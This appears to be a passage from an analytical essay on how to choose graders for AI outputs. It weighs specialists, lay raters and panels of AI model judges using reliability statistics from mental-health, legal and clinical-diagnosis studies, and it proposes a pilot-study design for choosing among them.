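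| Factor | ICC for one psychiatrist | ICC for the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical next steps and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

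Every figure for a single psychiatrist is below 0.40, which Jafari and colleagues give as the usual minimum. Much of the disagreement came from how strictly each psychiatrist scored. Psychiatrist A gave a higher score than psychiatrist C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in only 15%. On boundaries, meaning how well a reply sets out the chatbot's limits, A averaged 3.8 and C averaged 2.1. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, and that alone makes a high ICC almost impossible because C's scores varied too little to rise and fall with anyone else's.

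Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But alpha can also be negative when some graders consistently score higher than others. If one grader gave every reply a 4, another a 3 and the third a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, even though no grader's score ever fell when another's rose. The ICC for boundaries was slightly above zero, which suggests that the psychiatrists' scores rose and fell together a little.

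According to the paper's summary, the psychiatrists disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, but its figures show slightly more disagreement about replies that might reinforce hallucinations. The psychiatrists' scores differed from their average by 0.602 points on those replies, 0.598 on suicide, 0.566 on self-harm and 0.461 on ADHD, the lowest figure. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but is about a seventh of a point. It could have arisen because the replies about suicide varied more in quality, so the psychiatrists used more of the scale. ICCs for each topic would help to show whether it did.

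Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist after the scoring and concluded that each had a distinct, coherent outlook. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly satisfied if it couldn't. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and thought a safe reply could still fail if it was so cold that the person closed the chat. Psychiatrist C emphasised culture and circumstances. Since a chatbot lacks information about how isolated users are or whom they can turn to, C wanted it to be explicit about what it was.

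These outlooks explain the scores on boundaries well, but the evidence for them is weaker elsewhere. C's average scores for the two harm factors were 4.73 and 4.78 out of 5, the highest of the three. Jafari and colleagues say that high scores on these factors meant more harm, and conclude that C saw the replies as more dangerous and less helpful than the others did. But they also say that 5 was the best score on every factor. If that is right, C considered the replies safer than the others did, and the paper's account of C's outlook is partly backwards.

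Scores this close to the maximum also leave little room for agreement about which replies were more harmful. The psychiatrists also did not treat the eight factors as separate questions. Their scores for the severity and likelihood of harm correlated at 0.91. B seems to have treated empathy and boundaries as almost the same thing, since B's scores for the two correlated at 0.90, compared with 0.40 for A.

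These psychiatrists' ICCs (0.09 to 0.30) were similar to those of the lay graders in Chi and colleagues' study (0.08 to 0.29), but this doesn't show that psychiatrists agree no better than lay people, because the two groups did different tasks. The lay graders rated a different set of replies, and Chi and colleagues had deliberately picked some with a lot of endorsement and some with little, which makes agreement easier. Chi and colleagues also asked whether a reply contained a particular behaviour and gave an example for each level of it.

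### Would more training have helped?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that better calibration could not have resolved the disagreement, because the psychiatrists had already practised together, their scores reflected different clinical philosophies, and there was no correct answer for discussion to uncover. They also warn that longer training might lead the psychiatrists to adopt a common view just because they had spent more time together. In discussing the study's limitations, however, they acknowledge that further calibration might resolve some of the differences.

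Ninety minutes of training is short by the standards of counselling research. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, cite studies in which people learning to score counselling sessions received 39 to 40 hours of training and still agreed only fairly well on some aspects. Kumar and colleagues cite research on another scheme for rating emotional support, in which trained graders reached an alpha of 0.73. So training can produce good agreement about this kind of material, though not on everything.

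For boundaries, better instructions would probably have been enough. C and A were looking for different things in a reply, and the researchers could have asked about each of them separately:

1. Does the reply state that it comes from an AI?
2. Does it state that the AI is not a professional?
3. Does it suggest professional help?
4. Does it avoid presenting itself as therapy?

A and C could probably have agreed on the answers for nearly every reply without either giving up their clinical philosophy. They would still have disagreed about which of these features a good reply needs. Scoring can't settle that disagreement, so Jafari and colleagues are right that averaging a 4 and a 2 only hides it. But with agreed answers, a developer could decide what to require and reliably check whether each reply complied.

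Empathy would be harder to break up in this way. In Kumar and colleagues' study, experts agreed well on whether a supporter asked questions or gave advice, but less well on whether the supporter validated the other person's emotions. A psychiatrist who thinks a reply sounds cold may not be able to point to a sentence that makes it so.

We also don't know how much of the psychiatrists' disagreement came from inconsistency, because each of them scored every reply only once. Their pooled ICC was 0.27. If each psychiatrist's agreement with their own repeated scores would have been 0.9, perfectly consistent psychiatrists with the same outlooks would have agreed at about 0.30. If it would have been only 0.5, they would have agreed at 0.54, and a large part of what looks like a clash of philosophies would be noise. Boundaries may be an exception, since someone who gives a 2 to 92% of replies is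 likely to give most of them a 2 again.

Haldar and Hockenmaier note that existing benchmarks for generated text don't record how consistently individual human graders score the same text when they grade it again.

The interviews can't fill this gap. Jafari and colleagues already knew the scores when they looked to the interviews for explanations, and the psychiatrists may have described their scoring as more principled than it was. The researchers recommend that future studies ask experts to state their outlook before they start scoring. Using those statements to predict which replies each expert will mark down would be a much better test.

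### Panels that hide disagreement

Kiuchi and colleagues had 15 counselling experts, 11 of them with at least 10 years' experience, rate 18 complete counselling sessions in Japanese, in which one AI model played the counsellor and another played the client. They handled disagreement by averaging the 8 to 10 ratings that each session received. They used this average as their professional standard but avoided calling it a gold standard. They decided against a calibration exercise, partly because training a dedicated team for every new study would be hard to sustain.

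An average of that many ratings can be stable even if the experts disagree a great deal, as with a large panel of livestock judges. A stable average doesn't show whether the counsellors had similar views of what makes a good session or were divided into opposing groups.

Experts' grades can differ widely even when their average is reliable, as a study of German law shows. Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, had legal experts grade 45 answers to exam-style cases. People wrote 15 of the answers alone and 15 with AI help, and language models wrote the other 15. Three experts graded each answer out of 100, without knowing who or what had written it, on criteria such as whether the conclusion was right and whether the writer had applied the law to the facts.

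The ICC for the panel's average was 0.84. If the panel was the three experts who graded each answer, this implies an ICC of about 0.64 for one expert, more than twice the psychiatrists' pooled figure. Yet the highest and lowest of the three grades for an answer were 23.9 points apart on average. The ICC could be high despite this gap because the answers varied so much in quality. An expert could usually tell a good answer from a poor one, but whether a middling answer got the 50 points it needed to pass might depend on who graded it.

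Nagl and colleagues say that this spread is within the range known from German law schools. They cite a study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' exams on the German scale of 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest grades for an exam were 6.5 points apart on average. The spread in their own study was smaller, at 5.2 points on the same scale, but it came from only three graders, and a group of 23 will nearly always include someone harsher and someone more generous. If grades follow a bell curve, the gap between the highest and lowest grades should be about 1.7 standard deviations for three graders and 3.9 for 23.

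The typical grader in Nagl and colleagues' study was about 3.1 points from the average for an answer, compared with 1.7 points in Hufeld's. A bell curve seems to fit Hufeld's grades, since 42% were within a point of the average and a standard deviation of 1.7 would give 45%. If 23 experts had graded the answers in Nagl and colleagues' study, the highest and lowest grades might have been about 12 points apart. The cases in that study were harder than introductory exercises, which may partly explain the greater disagreement. No lay people graded the answers, so we can't tell whether they would have agreed less.

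### The comparison by criterion

| What graders judged | Experts compared with lay graders |
|---|---|
| Whether a summary's facts match the article | Experts agreed more (0.80 and about 0.50) |
| Whether a summary is fluent | Experts agreed slightly more (0.59 and about 0.50) |
| Whether a summary covers the main points | Experts agreed less (0.40 and about 0.50) |
| Whether a reply comforts the user | Experts agreed more (0.80 and 0.29) |
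| Whether a reply offers another perspective | Experts agreed more (0.69 and 0.27) |
| Whether a reply endorses the user's view | Experts probably agreed more (0.40 and 0.08) |
| Whether a chatbot sets out its limits | Psychiatrists agreed at 0.09; no lay graders |
| The overall quality of a legal answer | Legal experts agreed at about 0.64; no lay graders |

Experts had their largest advantage over lay graders when the researchers had divided support into named behaviours and described what each level looked like. Their training may have helped them recognise those behaviours. Or they may have read the instructions more carefully, since Chi and colleagues gave the lay graders an adapted version of the same scheme and had each one score only three replies. Kumar and colleagues also say effort may explain why crowd workers differed from experts. Researchers could test this by paying lay graders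 to study the full instructions and practise, then measuring how much of the gap remained.

The table also shows that experts' agreement is hard to interpret alone. Experts' agreement was about 0.40 both on whether a summary covers the main points and on whether a reply endorses the user's view. Crowd workers agreed more than the experts did about the summaries, but lay graders hardly agreed at all about the replies. On boundaries, where the psychiatrists' agreement was 0.09, lay graders could agree more or less than they did. Lay graders would agree almost perfectly if they all assumed that a chatbot must say it is an AI, or if the idea had never occurred to any of them.

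## How should graders of AI outputs be chosen?

An evaluator should choose graders by how accurately they grade answers she can check, and use agreement mainly to decide how many graders she needs. But she will probably see the agreement figures first, because she can calculate them without more data once several people have graded the same replies. Her next step depends on which group's graders agree with each other.

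### Only the specialists agree

If specialists agree and lay graders don't, the specialists are usually the better choice. Chi and colleagues found that two experts agreed at 0.80 when grading replies that comfort the user, while lay graders agreed at 0.29. If everyone's errors were independent, each expert would have an accuracy of about 0.89 and each lay grader about 0.54. But the experts came from the same university programme, so they may have learned some of the same mistakes.

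Lay graders could still be useful in larger numbers. If their errors were independent, the average of ten would be about as accurate as one expert. But averaging won't help if they all overlook something that experts notice. Chi and colleagues' method helps to detect such oversights. Their graders first said whether a behaviour was present and then rated its strength, so an evaluator can distinguish graders who missed an endorsement from those who noticed it and thought it mild.

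When experts are too expensive, an AI model may also be a better substitute than lay graders. Two AI models that judged whether replies endorsed the user's view agreed with the experts' ratings much more closely than the lay graders did.

### Only the lay graders agree

Crowd workers agreed more than experts about whether news summaries covered the main points. Their agreement could come from a shared error, so it is not enough reason to hire them instead of experts.

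Suppose the quality of a reply depends equally on accuracy and clarity, which are unrelated. Lay graders all score by length with a consistency of 0.85, but length correlates with quality at only 0.3. Two specialists score accuracy and clarity with a consistency of 0.9, but one puts 80% of the weight on accuracy and the other 80% on clarity.

| | Agreement | Accuracy of each grader |
|---|---|---|
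| Lay graders | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Specialists | 0.38 | 0.77 |

The specialists agree with each other about half as well as the lay graders do and are three times as accurate. Averaging the specialists' scores would raise their accuracy to 0.93, but only because the example puts the right standard exactly halfway between the specialists' standards.

So before the evaluator replaces the specialists, she should find out whether they are inconsistent or are applying different criteria.

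### Each group agrees on a different verdict

When experts and crowd workers judged whether summaries got their facts right, each group agreed reasonably well internally, but the two groups barely agreed with each other. The evaluator can settle a dispute like this by checking some summaries against the articles. If the crowd workers are less accurate, she might hope to compensate by hiring more of them, since they are cheaper.

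Whether that works depends on how far the lay graders share their errors. Suppose every grader has accuracy a, and any two graders' scores correlate at r. After rescaling, each grader's scores have a variance of 1 and a covariance of a with the correct scores. Averaging k graders leaves the covariance at a but reduces the variance to (1 + (k − 1)r)/k, because some of the errors cancel. Dividing a by the square root of that variance gives

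accuracy of the average = a√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

As k grows, this approaches a/√r. The table compares three kinds of panel:

| Graders | a | r | One grader | Three graders | Nine graders | No limit on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with independent errors | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Lay graders who share errors | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Lay graders with independent errors | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

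A panel of lay graders who share errors to this extent can't match even one expert, however large the panel is. If their errors were independent, sixteen lay graders would match three experts. Individual lay graders are equally accurate in both rows, but the ones who agree less make the better panel.

The problem would not be visible in the lay panel's own results, because the averages of two separate lay panels of nine would correlate at 0.95 even though each panel's accuracy was only 0.58.

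Non-specialists are sometimes preferable to specialists. In Kumar and colleagues' study of empathy, the crowd's judgments were closer than the experts' to recipients' own reports of how the replies had made them feel. If the evaluator wants to know whether users will find a reply comforting, people who resemble the users may be the right graders. And if the groups disagree about what makes a reply good, there is no correct score against which to measure either group's accuracy, so the formula doesn't apply.

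### Can training replace expertise?

Training can make up for a lack of expertise when the instructions contain what a specialist would know. In 1992, Shohamy, Gordon and Kraemer had teachers and people from other backgrounds rate writing, and gave some of the raters training. Background made little difference to the raters' reliability, but training improved it.

Davis (2014) got a similar result with experienced teachers scoring a language test. Their severity and consistency were already normal for such tests before they were trained or saw the scoring rubric, perhaps because they had seen example responses. Training then brought their scores closer to one another and to established reference scores. Further experience had little effect on how they scored.

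These raters could all read the language they were judging. A lay grader can learn to look for a wrong dose in a reply about medication, but won't recognise one without being given the right dose. The evaluator can include such facts in the instructions if she knows which ones will matter. Otherwise she needs a grader who will notice errors nobody anticipated.

More detailed instructions don't always help either. *CQA-Eval* (2025) tested GPT-4o with either broad or detailed instructions for grading answers to clinical questions. The detailed instructions did not consistently bring its ratings closer to the experts', and detailed yes-or-no ratings lowered agreement on every criterion. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, object that a rubric presupposes what makes an answer good. They cite research in which specialists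 who compared two answers directly were more accurate than those who followed a rubric.

Training may also make graders agree without making them more accurate. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* describes the ultimate goal of most training as making raters agree more. In 1984, Davida Charney questioned how essay-rating programmes achieved agreement. *Assessment criteria in a large-scale writing test* summarises her argument that reliability depended partly on peer pressure, monitoring and speed, and that raters had to read quickly and superficially because thoughtful reading made them less reliable.

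Two kinds of training can raise agreement by the same amount but have opposite effects on a panel. Suppose ten graders each have an accuracy of 0.6 and make independent errors. One kind of training teaches them to spot mistakes they had been missing. The other teaches them all to follow a rule that is no better than their own judgment, such as treating longer replies as more thorough.

| | Accuracy of each grader | Agreement | Accuracy of the average of ten |
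|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| After learning to spot mistakes | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| After learning the shared rule | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Although no individual grader becomes less accurate, the shared rule makes the panel much worse because it leads many graders to make the same mistakes. Before training, their mistakes mostly cancelled out.

The evaluator should test her graders on replies with known scores before and after training. If they agree more afterwards but aren't more accurate, she has taught them a shared habit. She should also keep the scores that graders gave before any discussion. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that three people labelled 299 items for whether an AI model had agreed with a user inappropriately. The kappas between pairs of labellers were 0.81 to 0.94, but they were calculated after the labellers had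 discussed the items in dispute. The paper states that these figures do not measure independent agreement.

When specialists hold different standards, training can only make graders apply the standard the trainer teaches. This is a legitimate use of training if the company has already decided what it wants its chatbot to do, but the graders' agreement is not evidence that the company decided well.

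### A pilot study

The evaluator can find out which graders she needs with a pilot. She might recruit six specialists and twelve lay graders, and give half of the lay graders the full instructions and some practice. If the trained half did as well as the specialists, she could save money by training people. Everyone would work alone and grade the same 200 replies, in a random order:

- 80 ordinary replies from the chatbot, 30 of which come back a few weeks later without warning
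- 60 replies whose correct scores she knows, including some that look better or worse than they are
- 30 pairs of replies that differ only in length

Each grader would need about eight hours if each reply took 127 seconds, the median time physicians spent on each comparison in Feng and colleagues' study.

To get replies with known scores, she can ask a specialist outside the panel to plant errors, such as a wrong dose or an out-of-date crisis number, in sound replies. Nobody can plant a definite error in warmth, so on that criterion the pilot can measure only consistency, agreement and the effect of length.

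In each pair, she would lengthen one version by restating what it already said. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that even specialists need this test. In their study, 149 physicians compared answers to clinical questions in their own specialties. When its answer was the longer one, every AI system won on accuracy more often than it lost, including the systems that usually lost. The longer answers may have been more accurate, since the study did not vary length alone. In the pilot, the extra words add no information, so any preference for the longer version is an error.

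Graders should also explain some of their scores in a sentence each. People may not know their real reasons, but a grader who doesn't mention a planted error probably missed it. A grader who mentions the error and still gives a high score has a different idea of what matters.

| What to compute | Favours specialists | Favours lay graders |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on replies with known scores | Specialists are clearly more accurate | The groups are about equal |
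| Best accuracy a lay panel could reach, a/√r | It is below the accuracy of the specialists she can afford | An affordable lay panel matches the specialists |
| Correlation between first and repeated scores | Specialists are steadier | Lay graders are as steady |
| Average gap between long and short versions | Only lay graders prefer the long ones | Only specialists prefer the long ones |
| Written reasons | Lay graders miss errors that specialists name | Both groups name the same errors |

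The evaluator can use the panel formula, which combines accuracy and agreement, to compare panels that cost the same. Suppose a specialist costs ten times as much as a lay grader, and she can afford three specialists or thirty lay graders. In the pilot, specialists have an accuracy of 0.75 and agree at 0.60, so three of them would reach an accuracy of 0.88. Lay graders have an accuracy of 0.55. If they agree at 0.35, thirty of them would reach 0.90, and she should hire them. If they agree at 0.50, thirty would reach only 0.77, so their higher agreement would be a reason to hire the specialists instead.

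She must calculate a and r from the same replies, because both depend on how much the replies vary in quality. The results will also be imprecise. If a grader's measured accuracy on 60 replies is 0.55, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.71. The pilot is therefore more useful for comparing groups than for ranking individuals, though it should still identify a grader who prefers every padded reply.

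### Model judges

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade other models, often in panels. A model should take the same test as a human grader, but its test should also include replies it wrote itself, to check whether it favours them.

Agreement among models is weak evidence that they are right, because they make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven model families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. He had 1,000 such items, each labelled by 100 people, and treated the majority label as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average. He estimated the number of independent judges that the panel was worth with

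k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

where c is the average correlation between errors. For nine models, this is 2.18. No number of similar models could be worth more than about 2.6.

The nine models' majority verdict was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two other sets of items, the best single model beat the panel. An evaluator would need items with known answers to find out which model was best, but the pilot would supply some. Weighting the more accurate models more heavily barely helped, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Choosing models from different companies didn't prevent similar errors either, since each of the three pairs with the most similar errors contained models from two different companies.

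When all nine models gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Unanimous answers were still more reliable, since the majority was right on 90.9% of unanimous items and 63.1% of the others. An evaluator could therefore send people the replies on which models disagree, as long as she also has someone check a sample of the unanimous verdicts. If 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong, a specialist who checked 30 would have a 94% chance of catching at least one error.

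Kohli's items were often ambiguous, and he counted the most popular label as correct. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on pairs of answers, one of which the benchmark marked as better. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.41 independent judges.

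Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models shared few errors with smaller open-weight models. A mixed panel of eleven models was equivalent to 3.83 independent judges, but its majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. Adding judges that make different errors therefore helps only if those judges are accurate enough.

Some of the apparent shared error may come from wrong labels in the benchmark. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong, and each model picks the truly better answer 97% of the time, with independent errors. Each model would then seem right 92% of the time, and the models' apparent errors would correlate at 0.59, close to what Hossain and colleagues observed. They tested the effect of adding wrong labels, but on the open-weight models, which made so many mistakes of their own that a few bad labels hardly mattered. Kohli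 had avoided this version of the benchmark because AI models helped set some of its labels. When accurate models all reject a label, the evaluator should have someone check it.

### A jury that matched a panel of doctors

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026), a study at a large public hospital in Johannesburg, shows how well a jury of models can grade diagnoses. For each of 300 cases, a panel of two specialists agreed on a diagnosis and then scored one AI model's diagnosis against it from 1 to 5. A jury of three other models scored the same AI diagnoses, and a second panel of doctors scored 30 of them. The figures below are rank correlations with the first panel's scores.

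| What they scored | Model jury | Second panel of doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| List of possible diagnoses at admission | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Clinical reasoning | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Patient safety | 0.52 | 0.29 |

The jury matched the first panel better than the second panel did on every score, but its advantage is less certain than it looks in the table. With only 30 cases, the second panel's 0.40 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.66. On weighted kappa, the jury and the second panel were almost level for diagnosis, at 0.44 and 0.41, because the jury was stricter than the doctors. Bassett and colleagues corrected for this strictness by fitting a conversion from the jury's scores to the panel's.

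The companion paper, *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?* (Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues, 2026), gives another reason for caution. The jury received the first panel's diagnosis as the correct answer. The second panel did too, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But the jury only had to judge how closely one diagnosis matched another, which is easier than judging a diagnosis from scratch.

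The jury also had the advantage of averaging three scores. *DistressBench* (2026), which tests how AI models respond to people in crisis, shows how much this can matter. Three clinicians agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.64, while the majority verdict of three models agreed with each clinician at 0.73 on average. If we treat kappa as a correlation, the average of three more clinicians who agreed at 0.64 would also match each of the original three at about 0.73. So the models may have been no better than clinicians individually, and the researchers say the result is not evidence of greater expertise. They also chose the panel, out of 455 possible ones, that best matched these clinicians' labels, which would inflate its measured agreement with them.

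Averaging the models' scores did little to remove the inpatient jury's most serious errors, because the models shared them. In eight cases, the first panel considered a diagnosis dangerous and at least one model rated it much safer. In five of those cases, a majority of the models did so. In one of the cases Rouillard and colleagues examined, though, the doctors on the panel had wrongly marked down a diagnosis for omitting tuberculosis, which it did include.

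To look further into possible mistakes by the first panel, Bassett and colleagues had their most senior doctors rediagnose the 20 cases on which the AI models' diagnoses differed most from the panel's. Nine of the ten models scored higher on average than the first panel when measured against the senior doctors' diagnoses. The evidence is limited because the cases were few and unusual, the senior doctors had seen both the models' and the first panel's diagnoses, and the model jury did the scoring. Still, when models agree with each other but not with a panel of specialists, that can be a good reason to ask for another opinion.

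Feng and colleagues' study of clinical questions was much less encouraging. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 made the same comparisons as the physicians, without a reference answer. Like the physicians, they generally ranked OpenEvidence, a specialised medical tool, first. But the three models' combined ranking of the four systems had an average correlation of −0.07 with the physicians' ranking. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, whereas Rouillard and colleagues found no such preference in their jury.

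With only four systems, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes this correlation by 0.33, so −0.07 is a rough figure. The physicians' ranking is also open to question, because OpenEvidence sent out the survey, about half of the physicians had accounts with it, and its lead was smaller among those who didn't. Still, the contrast with the Johannesburg jury suggests that models grade more reliably when they can compare a reply with a specialist's answer. An evaluator could have specialists write reference answers and use models to score replies against them.

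Even a fallible model may be a better grader than crowd workers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared a panel of models and a group of crowd workers with human coders on texts from 14 research papers. The models agreed more closely with the coders for 11 of the papers, with an average alpha of 0.33 compared with 0.20 for the crowd workers. Neither figure is high, and *CQA-Eval* sensibly recommends using models to supplement experts rather than replace them.

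### Choosing the panel openly

When specialists apply different criteria, whoever picks the panel largely decides the result. The psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study, for example, differed over how explicitly a chatbot must state its limits. Suppose lenient psychiatrists give a reply a 4, strict ones give it a 2, and a reply needs an average of 3 to pass. A panel of three would pass the reply if two members were lenient, but fail it if only one was.

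Hiring more psychiatrists wouldn't settle whether the reply should pass. If 60% of those available are lenient, a random panel of three will pass it 65% of the time and a panel of nine 73% of the time. A very large panel would nearly always pass it, but only because most of the available psychiatrists were lenient. If the evaluator recruited in another country, or from another school of therapy, the same reply might nearly always fail.

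An evaluator who chose graders for their agreement would make this decision without anyone noticing. If she dropped the strict psychiatrist as an outlier, she would lower the standard for every reply, but her report would show only that reliability had improved.

Jafari and colleagues cite research in which about 1,000 carefully selected examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task, so a few psychiatrists' standards could shape a chatbot's replies to everyone who uses it. They recommend that developers preserve disagreement among graders instead of averaging their scores. This is good advice for collecting and reporting scores, but a developer still has to decide how the chatbot will reply.

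The chatbot can sometimes meet both standards, as when a warm reply also says that it comes from an AI. But the standards can conflict, because a person in crisis may take a stock disclaimer as a rejection and close the chat. The developer then has to choose, and should say what it chose and why. It could ask candidate graders to describe their outlook before they grade, recruit people with each of the main outlooks, and publish how replies scored under each one. Readers who prefer the stricter standard could then see how the chatbot did by it.

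Using model judges doesn't remove the need to choose human graders. Bassett and colleagues corrected the scores from their jury of models by fitting them to 330 scores from the first panels of doctors, then used the jury to grade about 3,000 other diagnoses. If those doctors had been unusually lenient, every corrected score would have been too.
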